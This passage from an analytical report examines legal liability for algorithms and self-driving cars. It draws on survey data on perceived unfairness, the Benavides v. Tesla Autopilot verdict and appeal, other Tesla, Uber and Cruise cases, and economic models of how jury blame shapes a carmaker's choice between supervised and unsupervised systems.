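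In the first story, a very well-qualified job seeker submits a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. This might be unfair, but good candidates are turned down for many reasons. In the second story, a state agency makes a clear mistake. It flags an eligible unemployed worker's application for benefits as potentially fraudulent and denies it. Treyger and colleagues based this story on real systems, including one in Michigan that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

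Respondents were much more likely to think the process was unfair when it used an algorithm. In the job story, 65.3% thought it was unfair when an algorithm had assessed the applicant, compared with 23.4% when human-resources staff had. In the benefits story, the figures were 70.0% and 41.5%. The gap in the benefits story is probably a little inflated, because 74.4% of people who had just read about a hiring algorithm called the benefits algorithm unfair, compared with 65.4% of those who had read about human recruiters.

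Respondents seem to have worried mainly about mistakes. About 80% agreed that the hiring algorithm might not identify the best candidates, compared with 60% for the human staff. For the benefits decision, 72% thought the algorithm might make too many errors, compared with 56% for the officials. Overall, respondents suspected algorithms and humans of bias at nearly the same rate. Among people who thought the hiring process unfair, more suspected bias when humans had decided (73%) than when an algorithm had (63%), which fits Bigman and colleagues' finding that people see less prejudice in an algorithm.

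Treyger and colleagues then asked people to imagine that the decision had happened to them. The table covers only those who had judged the process unfair and gives the share who said they were likely to take each step. A class action is a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint.

| Story and decision-maker | Complain or appeal | Sue individually | Join a class action | Do nothing |
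|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job: algorithm | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| Job: staff | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Benefits: algorithm | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% | 23.8% |
| Benefits: staff | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% | 32.6% |

Neither difference for individual lawsuits is statistically significant. People were more willing to join a class action against the algorithm in both stories, and more willing to complain or appeal in the benefits story. Treyger and colleagues conclude that people were "slightly more likely" to use the law against an algorithm.

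That conclusion understates how many more suits an algorithm might attract, because it covers only people who thought the process was unfair, and there were far more of them when the algorithm decided. In the job story, 65.3% called the algorithm's process unfair and 24.6% of those would sue, which is 16% of everyone who read that version. The same calculation gives 6% for human staff. In the benefits story, it gives 30% for the algorithm and 17% for the officials. If people who thought the process was fair would never sue, the algorithm would attract about two and a half times as many lawsuits in the first story and nearly twice as many in the second. If some of them would sue anyway, the gap would probably be smaller.

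The groups in the table are also no longer random. Only about a quarter of respondents called the human recruiters unfair, and those people may be unusually suspicious or quick to complain. The algorithm upset a much broader group, which was still about as willing to sue, so the comparison can't show how the same person would react to each kind of decision.

The survey gives no sign that victims of an algorithm will give up because they can't work out who is responsible, as some legal scholars worry. Among people who thought the benefits decision was unfair but would probably do nothing, 15% said it was difficult to work out who was to blame when an algorithm had made the decision, compared with 27% when officials had made it. These groups were small, and Treyger and colleagues put little weight on their answers.

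The greater interest in class actions against algorithms may have little to do with blame. People may realise that others would have the same claim, since a faulty algorithm may have rejected thousands of applicants for the same reason, while a recruiter's bad judgment affects the people that recruiter assesses. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that replacing many human decision-makers with one algorithm creates common points of failure, which make it easier to combine claims. It adds that AI can make class actions harder when it treats each person differently.

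### How the differences multiply

A company's expected cost for an accident is the chance that the victim sues, times the chance that the victim wins, times the average award. Modest differences in each factor can therefore produce a large difference in cost. The table uses Rachlinski and Wistrich's results from judges for the chance of winning and the average award. The chances of suing are invented for the example.

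| | Taxi with a driver | Self-driving taxi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who sue | 20% | 30% | 1.50 |
| Suits that the victim wins | 51% | 67% | 1.31 |
| Average award | $256,000 | $330,000 | 1.29 |
| Expected cost per accident | $26,100 | $66,300 | 2.54 |

No single step raises the cost by more than half, but together they raise it about two and a half times.

The result is fragile because the chances of winning and the awards come from different stories. The median award was also the same for both taxis, and if the awards are treated as equal, the total ratio falls to 1.97.

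The three steps also affect each other. If more victims sue over a driverless taxi, the additional suits will probably include weaker claims that a victim of a human driver would have dropped. If the extra 10% of victims win only half as often as the others, the ratio is about 2.1 instead of 2.5.

These figures are costs per accident, and a safer car has fewer accidents. With a ratio of 2.54, a self-driving taxi that crashed 61% less often than a human driver would have about the same accident costs per mile. Walker Smith, writing on product liability and automated driving, expects the automated driving industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs than carmakers do today. Drivers and their insurers now pay for most driving errors, so a company that takes over the driving could pay more than it does now even if total crash costs were much smaller.

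### From a grievance to a verdict

In the RAND survey, between a quarter and two-fifths of those who saw unfairness said they would probably file a lawsuit, but only 9.2% of all respondents had ever sued anyone. Many may never have had a good reason to, so the figures are compatible, but the gap is a reason for caution because saying one would sue is easier than suing. Some answers were also inconsistent. For the benefits algorithm, 87.2% said they were likely to complain or appeal and 23.8% said they were likely to do nothing, so at least 11% said both.

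An injured person in the United States usually needs a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings, often about a third. The lawyer will turn down a case likely to cost more than it brings in. If the woman hit by the taxi in the Yellow Cab story could expect $14,000, a third would be less than $5,000. This might be enough for a simple claim against a careless driver, which an insurer may settle after a few letters, but it would not pay for an engineer to testify about sensor design. People may therefore be angrier at the driverless car and still find it harder to sue, at least when the injury is minor and the claim is about a defect.

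Most claims that lawyers accept end in a settlement, as some Autopilot claims against Tesla have. Suppose both sides expect a jury to award $100,000 on average, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. The victim is better off accepting anything above $80,000, and the company is better off paying anything below $120,000, so both have good reason to settle in between. If both sides learn that jurors are harsher on machines and now expect $130,000, the range becomes $110,000 to $150,000, and the company pays more even though no jury has decided the case.

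A case is more likely to go to trial when the two sides disagree about what a jury would do, which tends to happen in close cases. This makes the results of real trials hard to interpret. If everyone knows that jurors dislike driverless cars, companies will settle claims they would once have fought, and the cases that still go to trial will be those where the company has an unusually strong defence. Victims might then win no more often against driverless cars than against human drivers, even though jurors treat the cars more harshly.

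Companies also attract suits for reasons unrelated to machines. A robotaxi operator is easy to find and can pay a large award, while a private driver may have little insurance and no savings. Even a victim who doesn't care whether a machine was driving has more to gain from suing the operator. Comparing the number of lawsuits against robotaxi companies and private drivers would therefore mix the effect of the machine with the effect of the defendant. A fair test has to keep the defendant the same, as RAND did by having one organisation decide with either an algorithm or its staff.

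### A check against insurance claims

Insurers' records show what people did after real crashes, not what they said they would do. Waymo (2024) published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, using data from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. It covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

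| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Both injury claims were still open. With only two claims, luck matters a lot, and the long-run number for that distance could plausibly be as high as seven, which is still far below 26.

Even if people are much more willing to claim against a driverless car, this did not cancel out the drop in crashes. The judges' harshness probably wouldn't either. If victims won against Waymo 1.31 times as often and received 1.29 times as much, the cost of injuries per mile would still be about 13% of the figure for human drivers, because there were 2 claims instead of 26. However, one catastrophic crash with punitive damages could change that result.

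The figures can't show whether the surveys are right about suing. They come from *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, which uses liability claims to measure safety. That works best if people are equally likely to claim whether a person or a machine was driving. If victims were twice as likely to claim against Waymo, the injuries that could lead to a claim must have fallen by about 96% rather than 92%. The number of claims alone is consistent with either possibility. Filing an insurance claim is also a much smaller step than suing.

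*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers Waymo's crash record promising but narrow. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, says its members still lack credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses involving automated cars, and on repair costs. To test the surveys, researchers would need to match crashes involving automated company cars with similarly severe crashes involving human-driven company cars, and compare how many victims made a claim and how many went on to sue.

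## What juries and courts have decided in real cases

The best-documented verdict on a car that drives itself under a human driver's supervision is in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla only a third at fault for a fatal crash but ordered the company to pay $243 million.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. Its cruise control is limited to 45 mph off the highway, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator and was going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

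The two sides agreed on many of the facts. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set these out before the trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. He also knew that the car would not stop for stop signs, but he testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

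The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it never braked or warned McGee about any of them. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert. In one study Avery reviewed, distracted drivers needed more than five seconds to regain proper control, so the alert came too late to help. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

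### What the jury heard about Tesla

The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have had three more safety features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them as geofencing to keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Under Florida law, jurors can find a design defective if the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the car was not reasonably safe without it. Under either test, they have to judge a 2019 car by what engineers knew in 2019.

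The geofencing argument was probably the strongest of the three. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet it let them activate the feature on roads like Card Sound Road. The car could evidently detect the type of road, since its cruise control already had a lower speed limit off the highway.

Strong facts also supported the argument for a camera. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often got around these "strikeouts" by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final drive, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

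Tesla's argument about braking was stronger. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world could then brake automatically for objects off the road, and that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed none would have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. The Chamber of Commerce adds that a car designed to detect such objects might brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind.

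It was also hard to prove that Autopilot's design had caused the crash. The victims' experts admitted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car too. Other drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign and crashed.

The marketing evidence had a similar weakness. There was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's video describing the person in the driver's seat as there only "for legal reasons", or heard the claims of its chief executive, Elon Musk, who predicted in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars within about two years. McGee had probably watched other videos on Tesla's website or elsewhere, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), Judge Bloom also criticised the victims' lawyers for taking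 Musk's statements out of context.

After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of recordings that engineers can turn into a video of what the car detected. Tesla maintained for months that it had never received the full package from McGee's car. Experts for the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) confirms that Tesla had the data on its servers all along. Tesla called this an honest mistake, or negligence at worst.

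The victims' side asked Judge Bloom to decide the case against Tesla without a trial. She granted their motion only in part and, by Tesla's account, rejected the claim that the company had acted in bad faith. In October 2025, according to Electrek, a state judge in another wrongful-death lawsuit was much harsher, finding that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for court orders. Some later articles confuse the two rulings.

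In *Benavides* the jurors still heard about the data. Tesla says Judge Bloom let them consider it for liability but ultimately not as support for punitive damages. Jurors probably cannot use such evidence for one question and ignore it for the other.

Marchant and Bazzi predicted in 2020 that jurors would judge carmakers more harshly for boasting about safety and for concealing known problems. This trial involved such boasts and an accusation of concealment, so the result fits their prediction, but the jurors did not have to explain which evidence persuaded them.

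### The verdict in dollars

The jury deliberated for about seven hours. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Naibel Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129.0 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million |

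McGee's share of the compensation is about $86 million. He will not pay it, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), because he had already settled with the victims' side and was not a defendant. The judgment follows proportionate liability. Under full joint and several liability, Tesla might have had to pay McGee's share as well, probably minus whatever he paid in the settlement.

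If McGee had been the one suing, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes this rule and adds that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves. The verdict is therefore a better guide to what bystanders can expect from a lawsuit than to what drivers can.

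To award punitive damages, the jury needed "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence here meant conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard for people's lives or safety. Judge Bloom also told the jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources, though they could not award enough to ruin it. MacCoun found that a defendant's wealth by itself made little difference to mock jurors, but these jurors were told to consider it. Tesla was worth roughly a trillion dollars, so $200 million was about 0.02% of its value.

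### The appeal

Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

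Most of the money at stake in the appeal is the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The award is within that limit if it is measured against the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but it is nearly five times Tesla's share of them. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the limit to Tesla's share. The statute, on the Florida Senate site, raises the limit to four times in some cases where company decision-makers knew how dangerous their conduct was, and removes it if they specifically intended harm. Four times Tesla's share would be about $170 million, which is still less than the award.

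| If the appeals court... | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the verdict alone | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| limits the punitive award to three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| limits it to Tesla's share, as Tesla says the Constitution requires | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| removes it | $0 | $42.6 million |

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, and says the decision cost the company dearly. That is true so far, but if the appeals court removes only the punitive award, Tesla will owe less than $60 million, not counting interest and legal fees.

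The three-times limit would also make the fault shares matter more. Each percentage point of fault costs Tesla $1.29 million in compensation, and the limit would allow as much as $3.87 million more in punitive damages. A nine-point difference, like the one Rachlinski and Wistrich found among judges, could then change the amount owed by about $46 million in a case of this size.

One argument against the punitive award, made in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), is that the jury mostly blamed McGee. It isn't very convincing, because how much a company contributed to a crash and how bad its conduct was are separate questions. A company could bear a third of the fault and still have knowingly ignored a danger.

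Tesla's argument from an earlier case looks more serious. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the estate of Jeremy Banner, another Autopilot driver, seek punitive damages over his death. The court concluded, in an opinion reproduced in Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025* (2025), that the estate had not shown the level of negligence such damages require. Tesla says the evidence in *Benavides* was essentially the same and that a federal court applying Florida law has to reach the same result. Judge Bloom had this argument before her and let the award stand, so the Eleventh Circuit will have to decide how similar the two cases are.

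Tesla also objects to the compensation. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, though his lawyers had asked for $54 million, and awarded one of the parents $35 million rather than the $30 million requested. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspected that some judges used awards for pain and suffering to punish a company, and these jurors may have done the same. Or they may have found the injuries worse than the lawyers' figures suggested.

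### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street. In October, a Riverside County jury considered a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire. The crash killed Lee and severely injured two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The jury found that the car had no manufacturing defect.

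Lee had been drinking, but the jury cleared Tesla by only 9 votes to 3, the narrowest majority that California accepts in a civil case. The decision was closer than Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggests.

Who was hurt may partly explain the different outcomes. Hsu was responsible for supervising the car that injured her, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing by the road. But the passengers in Lee's car lost even though they weren't driving either.

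The quality of the evidence also differed. In the Riverside case, Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. In *Benavides*, both sides agreed that it was still engaged to some degree, and the recovered data showed what the car had detected.

The legal claims were different too. The Riverside jury had to decide whether something was wrong with Lee's particular car. The Miami jury could find against Tesla even if McGee's car had worked exactly as its engineers intended, because the plaintiffs claimed that Tesla should have designed it differently or given better warnings. That claim let the lawyers talk about years of company decisions. With only three trials, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the victims, the evidence or the claims.

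### Cases that ended before a jury heard them

Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* describes *Benavides* as remarkable for reaching trial, because courts had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla and the company had settled others. By February 2026, Electrek had counted at least four more Autopilot settlements since the verdict.

A settlement in June 2026 ended a case much like the Yellow Cab story. In 2023, after sun glare caused several cars to crash on an Arizona highway, 71-year-old Johna Story got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that a driver still has to supervise, hit her at high speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls her death the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation.

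Story's daughter had sued both Tesla and the driver. A jury would have had to divide the blame between a camera-based system that failed in glare and a driver who was supposed to be watching the road through the same glare. Federal investigators had found other crashes in which the system failed to recognise poor visibility or warned the driver too late. Those findings would have helped to show that the problem affected more than one car. The terms of the settlement are secret.

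In September, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of a driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31. His Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway at 70 mph in February 2023 with Autopilot on. His brother, in the passenger seat, suffered serious injuries. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the lawsuit blamed Tesla and Musk for leading Mendoza Martinez to trust the car too much. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car.

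Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading". *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation continue. At that early stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible enough to go forward, so Chhabria did not find that the name had misled anyone. But his ruling meant that a jury would probably hear a lot about Musk's promises.

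Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, describes a pending lawsuit over a crash in June 2026, when a Model 3 went through the front wall of a house near Houston and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. Her family sued Tesla and the driver within a week, relying on much the same argument as in *Benavides*. The driver said an automated system was on, but investigators had not confirmed it.

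### Who faces criminal charges

After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. A county attorney in Arizona said in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and got three years of supervised probation.

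The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, had found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, but it had also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators.

In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He got probation in 2023 after pleading no contest.

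Both cases look like examples of Elish's moral crumple zone, but a prosecutor did not need any bias towards machines to charge Vasquez, who was being paid to watch the road and was watching a television show instead. Proving that one person was inattentive is also usually much easier than proving that a company's decisions were criminal. Both cases ended in pleas, so neither shows what jurors think of operators.

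A company can face charges for what it does after a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. It also settled with the woman, so no jury had to divide the fault between Cruise and the driver who hit her first.

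### Companies that blame their chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada fully liable for its chatbot's error. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal described the airline as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

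The case involved a small sum of money, and an adjudicator decided it without a jury. A much more serious case concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's lawsuit to continue, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

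### Do the fault shares match the experiments?

The Miami jury put about twice as much blame on the human as on the company. In the experiments on supervised cars, people also mostly blamed the human more when both had failed.

Avery's experiments are the easiest to compare with the verdict, because participants used a single scale from the driver (0) to the AI or the company behind it (100). If we read Tesla's 33% as a position on that scale, it is well above the average of about 15 for all the accident reports when the company was at the other end. It equals the 33 for the report in which the car handed over control moments before the crash, though the exact match is surely a coincidence. It makes sense that Tesla's share was higher than the average, because Autopilot was still steering less than two seconds before McGee's crash, while in half of Avery's reports the driver had long been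 back in control.

The jury put more of the blame on the driver than Awad and colleagues' most representative sample did. That sample's ratings would translate into roughly 51% of the fault for the human and 49% for the car. The difference is probably partly because McGee was speeding and pressing the accelerator as well as failing to look, so he had done more wrong than a supervisor who only missed something.

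The comparison also has a deeper problem, because participants in the experiments mostly judged how the car had behaved in the last few seconds, while the jurors judged Tesla for decisions it had made over several years. Those decisions included where drivers could use Autopilot and what to do about drivers who kept ignoring its warnings. A jury might put a third of the fault on a company for such decisions without thinking the car itself had driven badly.

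Awad and colleagues feared that juries would focus on the driver and be too lenient with carmakers. In *Benavides* the jurors focused on the driver, but Tesla still faces one of the largest verdicts of its kind. Dividing the fault reduced the compensation awarded against Tesla by $86 million but did not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett points out that a self-driving truck has no driver to take two-thirds of the fault, as the driver did in Tesla's case. If a jury put all the fault for the same injuries on the truck's maker, the maker would owe $129 million in compensation, three times what Tesla owes.

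### Why these cases can't show a blame asymmetry

We can't tell whether the jury was harsher on a machine than it would have been on a person, because we don't have the same crash without the machine. The closest real comparison is with the drivers who ran the same stop sign in ordinary cars, but a victim of one of those crashes would have had little reason to sue the carmaker, so there is no equivalent fault share to compare with Tesla's 33%. A crash caused by a company's own employee, as in the Yellow Cab story, would be a better comparison, though the injuries, lawyers and jurors would still be different.

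There are also too few trials to estimate how often victims would win. Victims won one of the three Autopilot trials described here. If those three were a random sample of all Autopilot claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The Tesla cases that went to trial are far from a random sample, because Tesla and the victims chose which cases to try. Suppose a carmaker faces ten claims and would lose six of them in front of a jury. If it can spot most of its weak cases, it might settle five of those six and try the rest. It would then lose only one of five trials, and jurors would look much friendlier to carmakers than they are. Jurors can also look harsher than they are, if victims drop their weakest claims and the company refuses to settle. Tesla also seems to have changed its strategy after *Benavides*, so its trial record before 2025 may not be comparable with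 its record afterwards.

The size of the verdict is no better as evidence. Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes, and the jury could award them only after deciding that the company's conduct was much worse than careless. A case against an ordinary driver who missed a stop sign would not involve warnings from earlier crashes, advertising or engineers who could have changed the design. Juries have also punished companies severely over products with no automation, as in the General Motors fuel tank case. The Miami jury might have been just as severe with a carmaker that had ignored reports of bad brakes for years.

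## Economic models of liability and the choice of autonomy

A company deciding how much of the driving to automate has to estimate what crashes will cost it. Its expected liability is the number of accidents, times its average share of the fault, times the average award. A safer system reduces the number of accidents. But if it also removes the human supervisor, the company's share of the fault goes up, because nobody in the car is left to blame. If people dislike driverless cars, the awards may go up too.

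### When the safer system costs more

In an invented example, a carmaker can sell either a supervised or an unsupervised system, and each accident does $1 million of harm. Over the same distance, the supervised system has two accidents and the unsupervised system has one. Juries put 30% of the fault on the company if a driver was supervising. If nobody was, they put 90% on the company and award 20% more in damages.

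| | Supervised | Unsupervised | Unsupervised, without the higher awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total harm | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Company's share of the fault | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Award per accident | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Company pays | $0.60 million | $1.08 million | $0.90 million |

The company saves $480,000 by selling the supervised system, which does twice the harm. It would still save $300,000 if juries did not award 20% more against the unsupervised system, so the higher awards are not the main reason for the saving. The main reason is that removing the supervisor triples the company's share of the fault but only halves the number of accidents. For the unsupervised system to be cheaper for the company, it would need to cause less than a third as many accidents as the supervised one, or less than 28% as many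 with the higher awards.

This can happen even if juries are unbiased. When nobody is supervising the system, the company that built it is often the only party that could have prevented the crash, so it should bear most of the fault. Bias matters only if it makes the difference between the two shares larger than the facts justify.

The 30% is close to the 33% that the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned to Tesla, but no comparable verdict supports the 90%. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the study of cars with two drivers, offers a rough check because it reports separate blame ratings for the person and for the car or its maker. If we convert its ratings for a missed pedestrian to percentages, the car or its maker gets 32% of the blame for an ordinary car, 46% for a supervised one and 70% for a fully autonomous one.

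With shares of 46% and 70%, the company would pay $0.92 million for the supervised system and $0.84 million for the unsupervised one, even with the higher awards, so it would choose the safer system. However, a court would probably assign the company more than 70%. Participants gave 33 points out of 100 to the person in the fully autonomous car, who had no part in the driving, and a jury would have little legal basis for putting almost a third of the fault on a passenger.

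Punitive damages could also reverse the result, since juries don't have to reduce them by the driver's share of the fault. In *Benavides*, Tesla's 33% share and the punitive award together came to 1.9 times the victims' entire loss. In the example, one $200 million punitive award for every 830 or so supervised accidents would add about $240,000 to the cost of each, enough to cancel everything the company saves by keeping the supervisor.

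### Two opposite warnings

Awad and colleagues fear that if juries mostly blame the driver, the makers of shared-control cars will face too little pressure to improve them. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants because people blamed crashes on drivers. In their account, carmakers designed cars to protect people in a crash only after regulation forced them to.

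Rachlinski and Wistrich fear that judges will hold back driverless cars. Judges in their study put more of the fault on a taxi company when its car drove itself, and the two researchers warn that such judges might also make rules that delay a life-saving technology. They expect similar trouble for self-piloting ships and aircraft and for medical robots. They see the same attitude in Germany, which doubled its maximum liability for deaths and injuries when it legalised autonomous vehicles. The German change is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a higher maximum affects only claims above the old one. In a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they accept that people will eventually demand driverless cars if the cars prove safer, but warn that hostile judges could delay or distort the technology's development.

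Both warnings can be right because they are about different products. Suppose even-handed juries in the example would split the fault equally between the company and a supervisor, and award the same amount for either system. The table shows what happens if juries depart from this in one or both ways.

| How juries behave | Company pays: supervised | Company pays: unsupervised | Cheaper for the company |
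|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | $1.00 million | $0.90 million | Unsupervised |
| Too lenient on the company when someone supervises (30% instead of 50%) | $0.60 million | $0.90 million | Supervised |
| Too harsh on driverless cars (awards 20% higher) | $1.00 million | $1.08 million | Supervised |
| Both | $0.60 million | $1.08 million | Supervised |

With these numbers, either bias alone changes the company's choice, and the two together give it a much stronger reason to keep a human supervisor.

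The biases have opposite effects on how safe the company makes each product. With both biases, preventing one accident saves the company $300,000 if the system is supervised and $1.08 million if it is not. Suppose a better sensor costs $500,000 and would prevent one accident that does $1 million of harm. It is worth buying for either system, but the company would buy it only for the unsupervised one. Supervised cars would then be common and less safe than they should be, while driverless cars would be very safe but rare.

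The two groups' remedies don't conflict either. A country could set safety standards for shared-control cars and also get its judges to examine their first reactions more carefully.

Awad's participants considered backup systems that step in when a human driver makes a mistake. They blamed such a system much more for wrongly steering into a pedestrian than for failing to steer away from one. A company worried about blame might therefore design its system to intervene too rarely, even if intervening more often would prevent more deaths.

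### What buyers, insurers and the law can change

Buyers also owe damages in this example. The drivers who supervise the first system owe the other 70%, or $1.4 million. Suppose the owners of the unsupervised cars owe the remaining 10%, perhaps because they skipped a software update. With the higher awards, their share would be $0.12 million. Buyers as a group would therefore save $1.28 million by choosing the unsupervised system, which is more than the extra $0.48 million it costs the company. If the company raised its prices by a total of $0.8 million, the company and the buyers as a group would both be better off.

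If buyers know what they will owe and can pay it, this choice depends on the total that they and the company pay together, however fault is divided between them. That total is $2.0 million for the supervised system and $1.2 million for the driverless one. Juries would have to award twice as much against driverless cars, not 20% more, to make the supervised system as cheap.

Many drivers can't pay, though. Suppose each has only $100,000 in insurance and savings to cover an accident. Buyers would then expect to pay $0.2 million for accidents with the supervised system and $0.1 million with the unsupervised one. Switching would save them only $0.1 million, so they won't pay enough extra to cover the company's added cost, and the company again prefers the supervised system. Victims of the supervised system are left with $1.2 million in unpaid losses.

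The law can reverse this by making the company pay what the drivers can't. Under full joint and several liability, the company would pay $1.8 million for the supervised system and $1.1 million for the unsupervised one. Rules about who covers unpaid shares of the damages may therefore affect the company's choice more than a moderate bias among jurors does.

Who employs the supervisor also matters. A taxi company that builds its own cars and employs the safety drivers would pay the whole $2.0 million for the supervised system, so it has good reason to remove the drivers as soon as the cars are safe enough. A carmaker that sells to private owners does not have the same incentive.

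Insurers can make buyers aware of the cost of crashes in advance by charging more to insure a system that crashes more often. If they charge the same for every system, drivers who choose a riskier one don't pay for the added risk. A company can also buy liability insurance, but it still has an incentive to limit harm if its premiums reflect the damages juries are likely to award.

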